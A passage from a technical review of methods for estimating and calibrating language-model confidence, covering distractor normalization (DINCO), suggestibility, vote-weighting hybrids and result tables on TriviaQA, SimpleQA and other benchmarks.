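| All labels, with reflection and adjustment | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.740 |

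Reflection improved the ranking but nearly doubled the calibration error, and the adjustment reversed most of that increase. Having the model debate its choice instead of reflect on it gave nearly the same result, with an AUROC of 0.700 and an ECE of 0.322 before the adjustment. The complete method ranked answers best, but asking for a single number with reflection gave better calibration. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the low ECE of the single-number prompts partly to some labels being much more common than others in the data.

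The adjustment works only when the labels have a natural order, so you can't apply it to a list of names or cities. Even for ratings, it doesn't estimate the chance that the chosen label is exactly right, because it gives credit for near misses that would still count as errors. In the example, dividing 0.9 by the total of 1.5 gives 0.60 before the adjustment adds this credit.

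## Does it help to score each candidate separately and normalize?

Think Twice and Calibrated Reflection both use joint elicitation, in which the model assigns probabilities to all the candidates in one response. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that separate elicitation, with one prompt per candidate, often gives scores that total far more than 100%. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the excess to measure how inflated the scores are. If that measure is accurate, dividing each score by the total should remove the inflation.

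### Suggestibility

Suppose a model has no information about when the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan was born. It may give a probability of 60% when asked whether he was born in 1980, and 60% again when asked in a new conversation whether he was born in 1990, although at most one can be true. Wang and Stengel-Eskin use this example to illustrate suggestibility.

They add that this behavior may not be strictly irrational. The two prompts contain different information, and someone who knows nothing about the actor might reasonably assume that the questioner had a reason for naming 1980. That assumption fails in confidence estimation, where the claim is the model's own guess.

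In one extreme case, GPT-4.1 was asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered 2, but the correct answer is 3. When separate prompts proposed each whole number from 1 to 10, it stated 100% confidence in eight of them and 80% in the other two, which adds up to 960%.

Asking for all ten probabilities at once would hide this, because a model can make them add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, whether or not it knows anything about the mufti.

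### Deriving the correction

The derivation treats suggestibility as a multiplication. Let p(c) be the model's underlying confidence in a claim c, which nobody can observe, and let β(c) be the factor by which presenting the claim inflates it. The observed score is then

f(c) = β(c) × p(c).

Two assumptions make it possible to recover p(c):

1. Exactly one of the candidates is right, so their underlying confidences add up to 1.
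2. The factor β is about the same for every answer to a question, because the answers all draw on the same small area of knowledge.

Under these assumptions, the observed scores add up to β × 1 = β, so dividing any score by the total gives the underlying confidence.

In the table, presenting the claims first doubles every confidence. In the last two columns, it inflates the target's confidence by a further factor of 1.2.

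| Candidate | Underlying confidence | All doubled | Divided by total | Target inflated further | Divided by total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.444 |
| Second answer | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.324 |
| Third answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.231 |
| Total | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.16 | 1.00 |

Division removes the shared inflation exactly, but it doesn't remove inflation that affects only the target, such as own-answer bias. The scoring prompt at least doesn't encourage that bias, because it calls each answer a "candidate answer" and doesn't attribute it to the model.

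The multiplication also fails at the top of the scale, since no confidence can exceed 1. If suggestibility tripled all three confidences, the first two would become 1.20 and 1.05, and the model could only report 1 for both. After division, they would tie at 0.364. GPT-4.1's scores for the mufti question look like this.

The first assumption fails when the list is incomplete, which makes the target's normalized score too high, as in a Top-K list whose probabilities must total 1. Dividing by the total can raise the target's score even when the model gives every candidate a low score. For example, if the target scores 0.10 and two other candidates score 0.05 each, dividing by the total of 0.20 raises the target to 0.50. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore divide only when the total is greater than 1, so their correction can lower a score but not raise it.

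### How DINCO works

The full method is called DINCO, for Distractor-Normalized Coherence, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin published it at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. It has six steps:

1. The model answers the question. Its answer is the target.
2. The model generates distractors, which are other answers to the same question.
3. A separate prompt for each candidate asks whether it is correct.
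4. An entailment model gives each distractor a weight.
5. The target's score is divided by the weighted total, or by 1 if the total is smaller.
6. The result is averaged with the self-consistency confidence.

The source of the distractors depends on access to the model. With open models, the method generates them with beam search. When a commercial model reveals the most likely tokens at each position, the method starts an answer with one of the less likely ones and asks the model to complete it. If a model returns only text, the method uses a Top-K prompt to get a list of guesses, discards the probabilities in that list, and asks about each guess separately.

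Wang and Stengel-Eskin use the term "verbalized confidence" for both stated percentages and P(True). Most of their tests use P(True), but the text-only tests use stated percentages.

The weights prevent the total from counting the same answer twice. Suppose the target is "John Adams" with a score of 0.6, and the distractors are "Washington" and "George Washington" with 0.8 each. Simple addition gives a total of 2.2, so the target's normalized score is 0.27. The uniqueness weight halves each distractor's score because the two entail each other, which lowers the total to 1.4 and raises the target's normalized score to 0.43. A second weight measures how strongly a distractor contradicts the target, so a rewording of the target gets a weight near zero.

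One of the trivia questions asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the James Bond film *The Living Daylights*. Qwen3-8B answered "A gun", with a P(True) of 1.00. It also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, 0.92 to a set of keys, and 0.01 to a pair of binoculars. "A jar of pickles" and "A jar of pickled gherkins" each had a weight of about half, and "A secret weapon" had almost none because it barely contradicts "A gun". Dividing by the weighted total of 5.91 lowered the score for "A gun" to 0.17. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so the model's answer is arguably right. But the model was probably guessing, since it gave a bomb the same P(True), so a low score is reasonable even if the answer is right.

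The last step averages the normalized score and the self-consistency confidence. It uses both because the answer a model is most likely to generate often isn't the one it rates highest. In the main tests, Wang and Stengel-Eskin used five distractors and five samples. They also counted the target as a sixth sample, which raises agreement. If two of the five samples match the target, agreement is 3/6 = 0.50 instead of 2/5 = 0.40. Averaging 0.50 with a normalized score of 0.444 gives 0.472.

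### Are the totals higher for wrong answers?

If the model is most suggestible where it has the least knowledge, the total should be higher on questions it gets wrong. If it could instead detect its lack of knowledge, it would reject every candidate on those questions, and the total would be near 0. If it had firm misconceptions, the total would be similar on questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong.

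Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this using Qwen3-8B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten candidates for each. Both the mean and the median total were higher when the model's answer was wrong. Some wrong answers had totals near zero, so the model sometimes rejected every candidate. Many right answers had totals above 1, which the researchers attribute to educated guesses that happened to be correct. They found the same overall difference with GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA and with claims from biographies.

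Normalization can improve the ranking because wrong answers tend to have larger totals, and dividing by a larger total lowers a score more. If every question had the same total, division would rescale all the scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

### Results on short questions

The table compares methods on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 914 from SimpleQA. Self-consistency used ten samples, and Top-K asked for ten guesses. Sequence probability is the probability of the answer's tokens, and computing it requires no extra requests.

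| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Top-K | 0.341 | 0.604 | 0.338 | 0.632 |
| Sequence probability | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 |
| Self-consistency | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Normalized P(True) | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

Normalization alone improved the calibration and ranking of P(True) for both models, whereas temperature scaling can't change the ranking. DINCO had the lowest calibration error in both tests. Sequence probability ranked GPT-4.1's answers slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

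The comparison with Top-K isn't quite a fair test of joint elicitation, because Top-K uses stated numbers and most of the other methods use token probabilities. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tried asking for stated percentages in separate prompts. After normalization, Qwen3-8B had an ECE of 0.232 and an AUROC of 0.870, both still much better than with Top-K. But the distractors came from beam search, so the separate prompts may not account for all of the improvement.

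Averaging normalized P(True) with self-consistency helps calibration when the two scores err in opposite directions. For Qwen3-8B, the average had a lower ECE than either score alone. That would be impossible if both scores were too high at every level of confidence, so some of their errors must cancel. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the errors mostly didn't cancel. Averaging raised the ECE from 0.084 for normalized P(True) alone to 0.177, although the AUROC also rose, from 0.806 to 0.835.

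Normalization can also overcorrect. With Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, it raised the ECE of P(True) from 0.153 to 0.194. Because normalization only lowers scores, it probably made many of them too low. Averaging the normalized scores with self-consistency then reduced the ECE to 0.065.

### Saturation and the limits of more sampling

Raw P(True) scores are often saturated, meaning that many are at the top of the scale. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, 24% of wrong answers had a P(True) of 1, so even the strictest threshold accepted them.

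Wang and Stengel-Eskin measure saturation by the share of all question pairs whose scores differ. The share was 0.670 for P(True), 0.734 for self-consistency with ten samples, and 0.998 for DINCO. Random noise would also make scores differ, so a high share isn't valuable in itself. But DINCO's higher AUROC shows that its extra distinctions were informative.

Increasing the number of samples from 10 to 100 raised the share for self-consistency to 0.832 but barely improved its calibration or ranking. Extra samples can't reveal errors that a model repeats. DINCO remained better on every measure, although 100 samples took 7.6 times as much computation.

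DINCO needed 32% more computation than ten-sample self-consistency. A version that queries the model about each distractor immediately after generating it needed 10% more, with an ECE of 0.109 and an AUROC of 0.852.

Removing the entailment model raised the ECE of normalized P(True) from 0.171 to 0.358, worse than with no normalization. This happened because beam search often returns rewordings of the target, and simple addition counts each one as a competing answer. DINCO's ECE rose only from 0.097 to 0.130, since half of its score comes from agreement, but its AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.810. The choice of entailment model mattered little, as three alternatives gave DINCO an ECE between 0.088 and 0.108.

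### When the model returns only text

The results are much weaker without token probabilities, which many of the newest commercial models don't provide. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this case on SimpleQA by asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage and prompting it for a list of distractors.

| Method | GPT-4.1: ECE | Brier | AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
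| Self-consistency | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.212 | 0.748 |
| Normalized percentages | 0.213 | 0.270 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.262 | 0.595 |
| DINCO, text only | 0.161 | 0.251 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.199 | 0.697 |
| DINCO, with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.183 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.174 | 0.762 |

Text-only DINCO was better calibrated than self-consistency for both models but ranked answers worse. For GPT-4.1, the two effects canceled out in the Brier score. Counting matching samples, without using distractors, would be a better way to decide which of GPT-4.1's answers to accept.

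The mufti question comes from this test and suggests what went wrong. When a model states 100% for almost every candidate, the total is close to the number of candidates. With ten such candidates, the target's normalized score is about 0.10, however plausible the target is.

Stated percentages can't be the whole problem, because they worked almost as well as P(True) for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, where DINCO with stated percentages had an ECE of 0.117 and an AUROC of 0.857. But the distractors in that test came from beam search, which found answers the model was likely to generate, whereas a list of the numbers from 1 to 10 may not reflect much of what the model would answer. The text-only test changed both the source of the distractors and the form of the scores, so we can't tell from it which change hurt the results more.

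### Claims in longer texts

Wang and Stengel-Eskin also applied DINCO to biographies of 183 people. They used a tool called FActScore to split each biography into short claims and check them against Wikipedia. They generated distractors by prompting the model for a similar but false claim that could fool someone with only superficial knowledge. One example in the prompt changes "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" to say that he was born in Kenya. They measured agreement by how much other sampled biographies supported the claim.

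| Method | Qwen3-8B: ECE | AUROC | Gemma 3 4B: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.433 | 0.625 | 0.527 | 0.683 |
| Self-consistency | 0.162 | 0.771 | 0.197 | 0.787 |
| Normalized P(True) | 0.191 | 0.681 | 0.123 | 0.726 |
| DINCO | 0.076 | 0.767 | 0.172 | 0.793 |

DINCO improved calibration here, and although it ranked claims no better than agreement did, it was better at identifying which biographies were more accurate overall. The correlation between a biography's average confidence and its share of correct claims rose from 0.468 to 0.518 for Qwen and from 0.629 to 0.724 for Gemma.

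The division fits this task less well because it assumes a clear set of alternatives, exactly one of which is true. A year of birth has such a set, but a claim like "He has a distinctive voice", which appeared in one of the biographies, does not.

### Training a model to state the normalized score

Separate scoring requires several requests for each answer. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid most of these requests by training the model to output the normalized score directly. Their method, SECL, needs no answer key. As it works through a stream of questions, it adjusts a small set of added weights to move the model's stated confidence toward normalized P(True). It trains only when a change in the model's output suggests that a new type of question has begun, so it trained on only 6% to 26% of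 the questions.

The normalization is simpler than DINCO's. It raises each candidate's P(True) to the power 1/T and divides by the sum of the results, so T = 1 is plain division. It has no entailment weights or minimum total, and it doesn't include agreement. This formula is from the paper's appendix. The main text exponentiates P(True)/T instead, but with four distractors and the T used for Llama 3.2-3B, that formula can't produce a score above 0.51, and the paper reports higher scores.

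Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions about mathematics, general knowledge, science and common misconceptions. They also independently tested the DINCO method.

| Model | Stated confidence: ECE | AUROC | Normalized P(True): ECE | AUROC | SECL: ECE | AUROC | DINCO: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.510 | 0.065 | 0.694 | 0.050 | 0.587 | 0.101 | 0.762 |
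| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.684 | 0.120 | 0.718 | 0.083 | 0.643 | 0.117 | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.558 | 0.141 | 0.650 | 0.056 | 0.548 | 0.408 | 0.566 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.600 | 0.154 | 0.675 | 0.110 | 0.521 | 0.110 | 0.749 |

Normalization accounted for most of the reduction in ECE. For Llama 3.2-3B, normalizing P(True) lowered its ECE from 0.161 to 0.065, and training then lowered it slightly further, to 0.050.

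In every case, the trained models' confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones than normalized P(True) was, and for three models it was worse than before training. Llama 3.2-3B was right 57.7% of the time, so stating 0.577 for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.244. SECL's score was 0.241, only slightly better. For Gemma and Phi, SECL's Brier score was worse than if the model had stated its average accuracy for every answer. Much of SECL's low calibration error therefore comes from confidence that matches the average accuracy without separating right answers from wrong ones.

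DINCO had the best AUROC on three of the four models but failed on Gemma 2-2B, where its ECE was 0.408. Hedna and colleagues attribute the failure to the entailment weights. Another possible cause is that DINCO took its answers from beam search, which lowered Gemma's accuracy from 51.6% to 32.7%. That drop could add up to 0.19 to the ECE even with the same confidence scores. Accuracy also fell by about 11 or 12 percentage points on the other three models, so DINCO and SECL often scored different answers.

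Normalization did not help every model. Qwen 2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.247 with stated confidence and at least 0.257 with normalized P(True) at all six values of T the researchers tried.

### Joint and separate scoring compared directly

DINCO differs from Top-K in several ways, so its results don't isolate the effect of separate prompts. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) ran two experiments in which the main difference was whether the model scored related claims together.

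One used short descriptions of people and two statements about each person, A and B. "A and B" can't be more probable than B alone. With separate prompts, the probability of "A and B" minus the probability of B was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with a joint prompt in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Asking about related claims together made the numbers fit the rules of probability better, as Wang and Stengel-Eskin would expect, but the effect was small in these newer models.

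The other experiment measured accuracy by comparing the models' probabilities with known correct probabilities. Each question had three options, exactly one of which could be true. Jhang tested Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6, all without extended reasoning. The errors in the table are in percentage points.

| How the model gave its probabilities | Average total | Error before dividing by the total | Error after |
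|---|---|---|---|
| Together, with a required total of 100% | 102.6% | 9.05 | 8.67 |
| Together, with no required total | 101.1% | 7.63 | 7.40 |
| In separate prompts | 100.3% | 8.44 | 6.96 |

Normalizing the scores afterwards, instead of requiring them to add up to a set total, reduced the error by 1.27 points. Wang, Ma and Liu also found that this improved calibration on multiple-choice questions. Scoring each candidate in a separate prompt reduced the error by a further 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 1.37 to an increase of 0.46, so the experiment found no clear benefit, though it can't rule out a modest one.

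The separate scores for each question added up to almost exactly 100% on average, so these questions showed no overall inflation. Dividing each score by its question's total still lowered the error from 8.44 to 6.96, so some totals must have been above 100% and others below. The division was correcting inconsistency between prompts, not the suggestibility that DINCO was designed to remove.

The difference from the mufti question may come from how much basis the model has for judging the options. Suggestibility should be weak when the model has some basis and the options are few and complete. On such questions, scoring all the options in one prompt and dividing each score by the total works about as well as using three separate prompts, with a third as many requests.

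## How can agreement and stated confidence be combined in one score?

DINCO is a hybrid score that averages normalized confidence with self-consistency confidence. Some other hybrids weight each sample's vote by the confidence stated with it, while others add or multiply two separate scores.

### Weighting each vote by its stated confidence

Xiong and colleagues call their version Avg-Conf. The model answers a question several times and states a confidence with each answer. The score is

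Avg-Conf = (sum of the confidences stated with the target answer) / (sum of all the stated confidences).

Suppose five responses are A at 90%, A at 80%, B at 60%, A at 90% and B at 70%. The confidences for A add up to 260 and all five add up to 390, so A scores 260/390 = 0.667. The self-consistency confidence for A, which only counts answers, is 3/5 = 0.6. The combined score is higher because the model stated more confidence when it answered A than when it answered B.

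If every response states the same confidence, Avg-Conf equals the share of responses that give the answer. Overconfidence that multiplies every confidence by the same factor doesn't change the score either. The drawback is that the score doesn't reflect the overall level of confidence. Five responses that all answer A give a score of 1, whether the model stated 95% each time or 20%.

Avg-Conf stays close to vote counting when the stated confidences are close together. If they all lie between 80% and 100%, as most did for chatbots in 2023, an answer with three votes out of five scores between 0.545 and 0.652. These small differences can still improve the ranking because they separate answers that counting would leave tied at 0.6.

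With five responses from GPT-3.5, replacing counting with Avg-Conf lowered the average ECE over five datasets from 0.187 to 0.148 and raised the average AUROC from 0.730 to 0.745. Most of the AUROC gain came from the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, where AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.662. On GSM8K, AUROC barely changed and ECE rose from 0.063 to 0.093.

An earlier version of the paper reports the same figures for a different formula, so it is unclear which formula produced them. The older formula takes an average over all responses, counting a response's stated confidence if it gives the target answer and one minus that confidence if it gives another answer. For the example, this is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.3)/5 = 0.66, almost the same as Avg-Conf. But if all five responses gave the target answer with 20% confidence, the score would be 0.2 under the older formula and 1 under Avg-Conf.

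### Using only the order of the guesses

A model may be better at ranking two answers than at giving each a probability. Xiong and colleagues designed Pair-Rank on this assumption. It needs several Top-K lists for the same question and uses only the order of the guesses, not their probabilities.

The method treats each list as a series of random draws in which no answer can repeat. Each answer A that appears in any list has a fixed probability P(A). The method looks for the probabilities that best fit the observed lists, then uses P(A) as the confidence in A.

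Consider the first draw that produces either A or B. If the answers drawn before it have a total probability of R, this draw produces A with probability P(A)/(1 − R) and B with probability P(B)/(1 − R). Given that it produces one of the two, the probability that it is A is

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)),

because 1 − R cancels. The result doesn't depend on the earlier draws, so it is also the probability that A is ahead of B in a list. If only one of the two is on the list, that one counts as ahead.

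Suppose A and B are the only answers, and A ranks above B in four of five lists. If p is the probability of A, the likelihood of these orders is p⁴(1 − p). This likelihood is highest where the derivative of its logarithm is zero, so 4/p = 1/(1 − p) and p = 0.8.

With two answers, the result is the same as counting first guesses. With three or more, the lower positions also matter. Suppose three lists are in the order A, B, C and two are in the order B, C, A. A is the first guess in three of the five lists, but B is never last and is always ahead of C. Maximizing the likelihood over all pairs gives B about 0.51, A 0.38 and C 0.11. This improves on counting first guesses only if the model's lower guesses contain useful information.

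The assumption of random draws is a weak point. If a model writes the same list every time, the best-fitting probability for its first guess is 1, no matter how doubtful that guess is. The probabilities must also total 1 over the listed answers, so a right answer that is missing from every list gets a probability of 0.

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues compared counting, Avg-Conf and Pair-Rank using GPT-4 on six datasets. The average ECE was 0.120 for counting and 0.069 for Pair-Rank. The published average for Avg-Conf is 0.148, but the six individual results average 0.115, so at least one of these figures must be a misprint. Pair-Rank had the lowest average either way. Its ECE of 0.028, which the paper highlights, comes from a single dataset.

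All three methods ranked correct answers above wrong ones about equally well, with average AUROCs between 0.669 and 0.676. On GSM8K, Avg-Conf scored only 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Xiong and colleagues recommend Pair-Rank when the exact confidence matters and Avg-Conf for detecting wrong answers. The GPT-4 averages support the advice about Pair-Rank but give little reason to prefer Avg-Conf to counting.

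### Adding two separate scores

In Avg-Conf, the model states its confidence in the same response as its answer. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, instead ask the model to judge the target answer in a separate prompt. Their method, BSDetector, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question at a temperature of 0. Its answer is the target.
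2. The model answers five more times at a temperature of 1, reasoning step by step. The agreement score measures how well these answers match the target, using an entailment model and a check for exact matches.
3. The model judges whether the target is correct, incorrect or uncertain, and a follow-up asks if it is really sure. The replies count as 1, 0 and 0.5, and their average is the self-assessment score.
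4. The confidence is 0.7 × agreement + 0.3 × self-assessment.

Chen and Mueller offered three options because the model nearly always rated itself above 90 on a scale from 0 to 100.

If agreement is 0.6 and the model replies "correct" and then "not sure", self-assessment is 0.75 and the confidence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.645. If all five samples match the target but the model calls the target incorrect both times, the confidence is still 0.7, so self-assessment can lower the score by at most 0.3.

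The table gives the AUROC for GPT-3.5. SVAMP is another set of math word problems.

| Dataset | Agreement, no reasoning | Self-assessment | BSDetector, no reasoning | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

The full method was the best on every dataset, but combining the signals explains only part of the gain. When the five samples came from a prompt that didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning ("no reasoning"), the combination was only 0.006 better than self-assessment alone on GSM8K. The rest of the gain came from the reasoning.

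The target answer came from a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning, and GPT-3.5 got only 47% of the GSM8K problems right that way. Comparing the target with reasoned answers therefore partly checks it against more accurate answers. Agreement alone would benefit from this check too, but Chen and Mueller didn't test agreement with reasoned samples on its own.

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 were fixed in advance. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026) instead fits the combination to labeled data, so the weights can reflect how informative each signal is on a particular task. Fitting requires questions with known answers.

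### Multiplying them

Multiplying the two signals gives a low score whenever either one is low. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes one such method, SteerConf. It asks the same question with several prompts that push the model toward more or less confidence. The score is the product of the average stated confidence μ, the share of responses that give the most common answer, and 1/(1 + σ/μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the stated confidence. The last factor shrinks when the stated confidence varies between prompts.

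If the five responses from the Avg-Conf example came from five such prompts, the average confidence would be 0.78, the share 0.6 and the last factor 0.87. The score, which is their product, would be 0.41. No factor can exceed 1, so the score is never higher than the agreement.

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler product, multiplying each answer's share of the responses by the average confidence stated with it. The highest product is the Top Weighted Score. If 12 of 20 responses choose option A with an average confidence of 80% and the other eight choose B with an average of 90%, A gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and B gets 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the Top Weighted Score is 0.48.

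Avg-Conf and the Top Weighted Score add up the same confidences, but Avg-Conf divides the result by the sum of all the stated confidences, while the Top Weighted Score divides it by the number of responses. The table shows answer A's score under each formula.

| Five responses | Counting | Avg-Conf | Share × average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 90, 80 and 90; B at 60 and 70 | 0.60 | 0.667 | 0.52 |
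| A at 60, five times | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| A at 60, three times; B at 90, twice | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

In the second row, only the product reflects the model's stated uncertainty about an answer it always gives. But overconfident statements inflate the product, whereas uniform overconfidence cancels out in Avg-Conf.

The radiologists tested the score on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, each with five options. They collected 20 responses per case from each of four models.

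| Model | AUROC: first stated confidence | AUROC: majority share | AUROC: Top Weighted Score | ECE: majority share | ECE: Top Weighted Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

The hybrid had a higher AUROC than the majority share for all four models, but by at most 0.052, and the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.2 wide. For Claude, the confidence stated in the first response had a higher AUROC than the hybrid and required only one response instead of 20. But these AUROCs weren't all computed on the same answers, because the first stated confidence applies to the first response and the majority share applies to the most common answer.

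Han, Shin and colleagues emphasize that the Top Weighted Score was the only measure to reach statistical significance for every model. For GPT-4o, though, its p-value of 0.04 was barely lower than the 0.07 for the first stated confidence. They also devised the score on the same 94 cases they used to test it, so it may do worse on new ones.

Calibration improves more, but a simpler correction might have achieved much of that improvement. The models probably repeated their answers more often than they were right, so the majority share was probably too high as a measure of confidence, and multiplying it by a number below 1 always lowers it. Rescaling the majority share using some cases with known answers would also have lowered the scores.

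### Choosing a better answer

A weighted vote can also help choose which answer to return, as in the CISC method from *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025). The model gives each of its responses a confidence score c, and each response's vote gets a weight proportional to exp(c/T). The answer with the largest total weight wins. T is separate from the sampling temperature, and the researchers tuned it on a tenth of the questions. When T is very large, all votes count almost equally, and when it is close to zero, the most confident response alone determines the result.

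Suppose three responses answer A with confidence 0.6 and two answer B with confidence 0.9. A wins an ordinary vote, and Avg-Conf gives a tie. With CISC, A's share of the weight is 0.53 at T = 1, 0.45 at T = 0.5 and 0.07 at T = 0.1, so the winner depends on T.

Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine open models on four sets of reasoning questions. With P(True) as the confidence, CISC with ten responses was as accurate as an ordinary vote with an average of 18.6, so it needed 46% fewer responses. With stated scores from 0 to 100, which don't require token probabilities, it needed 30% fewer. With the same number of responses, CISC was only slightly more accurate than an ordinary vote, by 1.1% with P(True) and 0.4% with stated scores.

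The best-calibrated confidence scores were the least useful. When the models rated each response as 0 or 1, the ECE after temperature scaling was only 0.005, compared with 0.030 for P(True), but the saving was just 10%. Good calibration, like a high AUROC, can come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, which doesn't help in a vote between answers to the same question.

Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore paired right and wrong responses to the same question and measured how often the right one had the higher confidence. It did in 62.3% of pairs with P(True), 59.0% with the probability of the response's tokens, 56.1% with stated scores from 0 to 100, and 52.2% with the ratings of 0 or 1. The methods ranked in the same order by how many samples they saved. P(True) was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, but it still saved nearly half of the samples.

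### Turning the samples into a multiple-choice question

Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, combine sampling and self-assessment without adding or multiplying any scores. They use the samples to find alternatives and then ask the model to choose:

1. The model gives its most likely answer, which is the target, and eight sampled answers.
2. An entailment model helps group the answers by meaning. It can put two answers in one group even if neither implies the other, as long as they don't contradict each other.
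3. Each group becomes an option in a multiple-choice question, followed by "None of the above".
4. The model answers this question. The confidence in the target is the probability of the token for its option.

If the samples for a history question are "Washington", "George Washington" and "John Adams", the options are Washington, John Adams and "None of the above". The formula doesn't use the number of samples in each group, so an answer that appeared once counts as an option just like one that appeared eight times. Agreement affects the score only by determining which alternatives the model receives.

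Cao and colleagues tested seven open models on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google. The table gives the AUROC for three of the models. The method treats every sample as its own option if grouping is removed, and reduces to P(True) if sampling is removed.

| Model | TriviaQA: full method | No grouping | No sampling | Natural Questions: full method | No grouping | No sampling |
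|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.850 | 0.741 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.935 | 0.901 | 0.886 | 0.853 | 0.742 | 0.799 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.924 | 0.895 | 0.789 | 0.821 | 0.766 | 0.659 |

Showing alternatives helped every model after the method merged duplicates. Without merging, the alternatives sometimes made the scores worse. For Qwen2.5-32B, listing the raw samples gave a lower AUROC than showing no alternatives, because rewordings of the target take probability away from it. The method also improved calibration, with a Brier score of 0.160 for Qwen2.5-32B on Natural Questions, compared with 0.192 for P(True).

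These results may not carry over to commercial chatbots. The method requires token probabilities, and at least four of the seven models were base versions, which lack the additional training that tends to make a model's probabilities less accurate. The grouping step also puts the target's group first, so if the options keep that order, a model that favors option A will give every target too much confidence.

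### When combining helps and when it can't

A score that combines agreement and stated confidence improves the ranking when the two signals are wrong about different answers. In the table, agreement is misleading about one wrong answer, and stated confidence is misleading about the other.

| Answer | Agreement | Stated confidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
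| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |

Agreement and stated confidence each order three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong answer correctly, so each has an AUROC of 0.75. Their average orders all four correctly, for an AUROC of 1. But if the model had stated a confidence of 0.95 for the wrong answer with an agreement of 0.8, that answer would average 0.875 and rank above both right ones. The AUROC of the average would then be 0.5, lower than that of agreement alone.

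The possible gain from combining the two signals depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose both signals have an AUROC of 0.75, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. The average of the two signals then has an AUROC of 0.83 if the errors are independent, 0.78 if their correlation is 0.5, and 0.75 if they are identical.

Wang and Zhang's comparison suggests that the errors often differ. They tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, on three sets of open-ended questions. A single Top-2 response had an average AUROC of 0.746. Drawing five such responses, grouping the answers by meaning and averaging the stated confidence for each group raised the AUROC to 0.820. The best of eleven methods that use only the differences between answers reached 0.783, also with five responses. Del and colleagues likewise found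 that the two signals complement each other in reasoning models.

However, better ranking can come with worse calibration. GPT-5-mini correctly answered about 93% of the questions in CoQA, a reading comprehension test. Using five responses instead of one raised the AUROC of its Top-2 confidence, but also raised the ECE from 0.024 to 0.169. Wang and Zhang suggest that when a model is nearly always right, even a few inconsistent samples can push its confidence too low.

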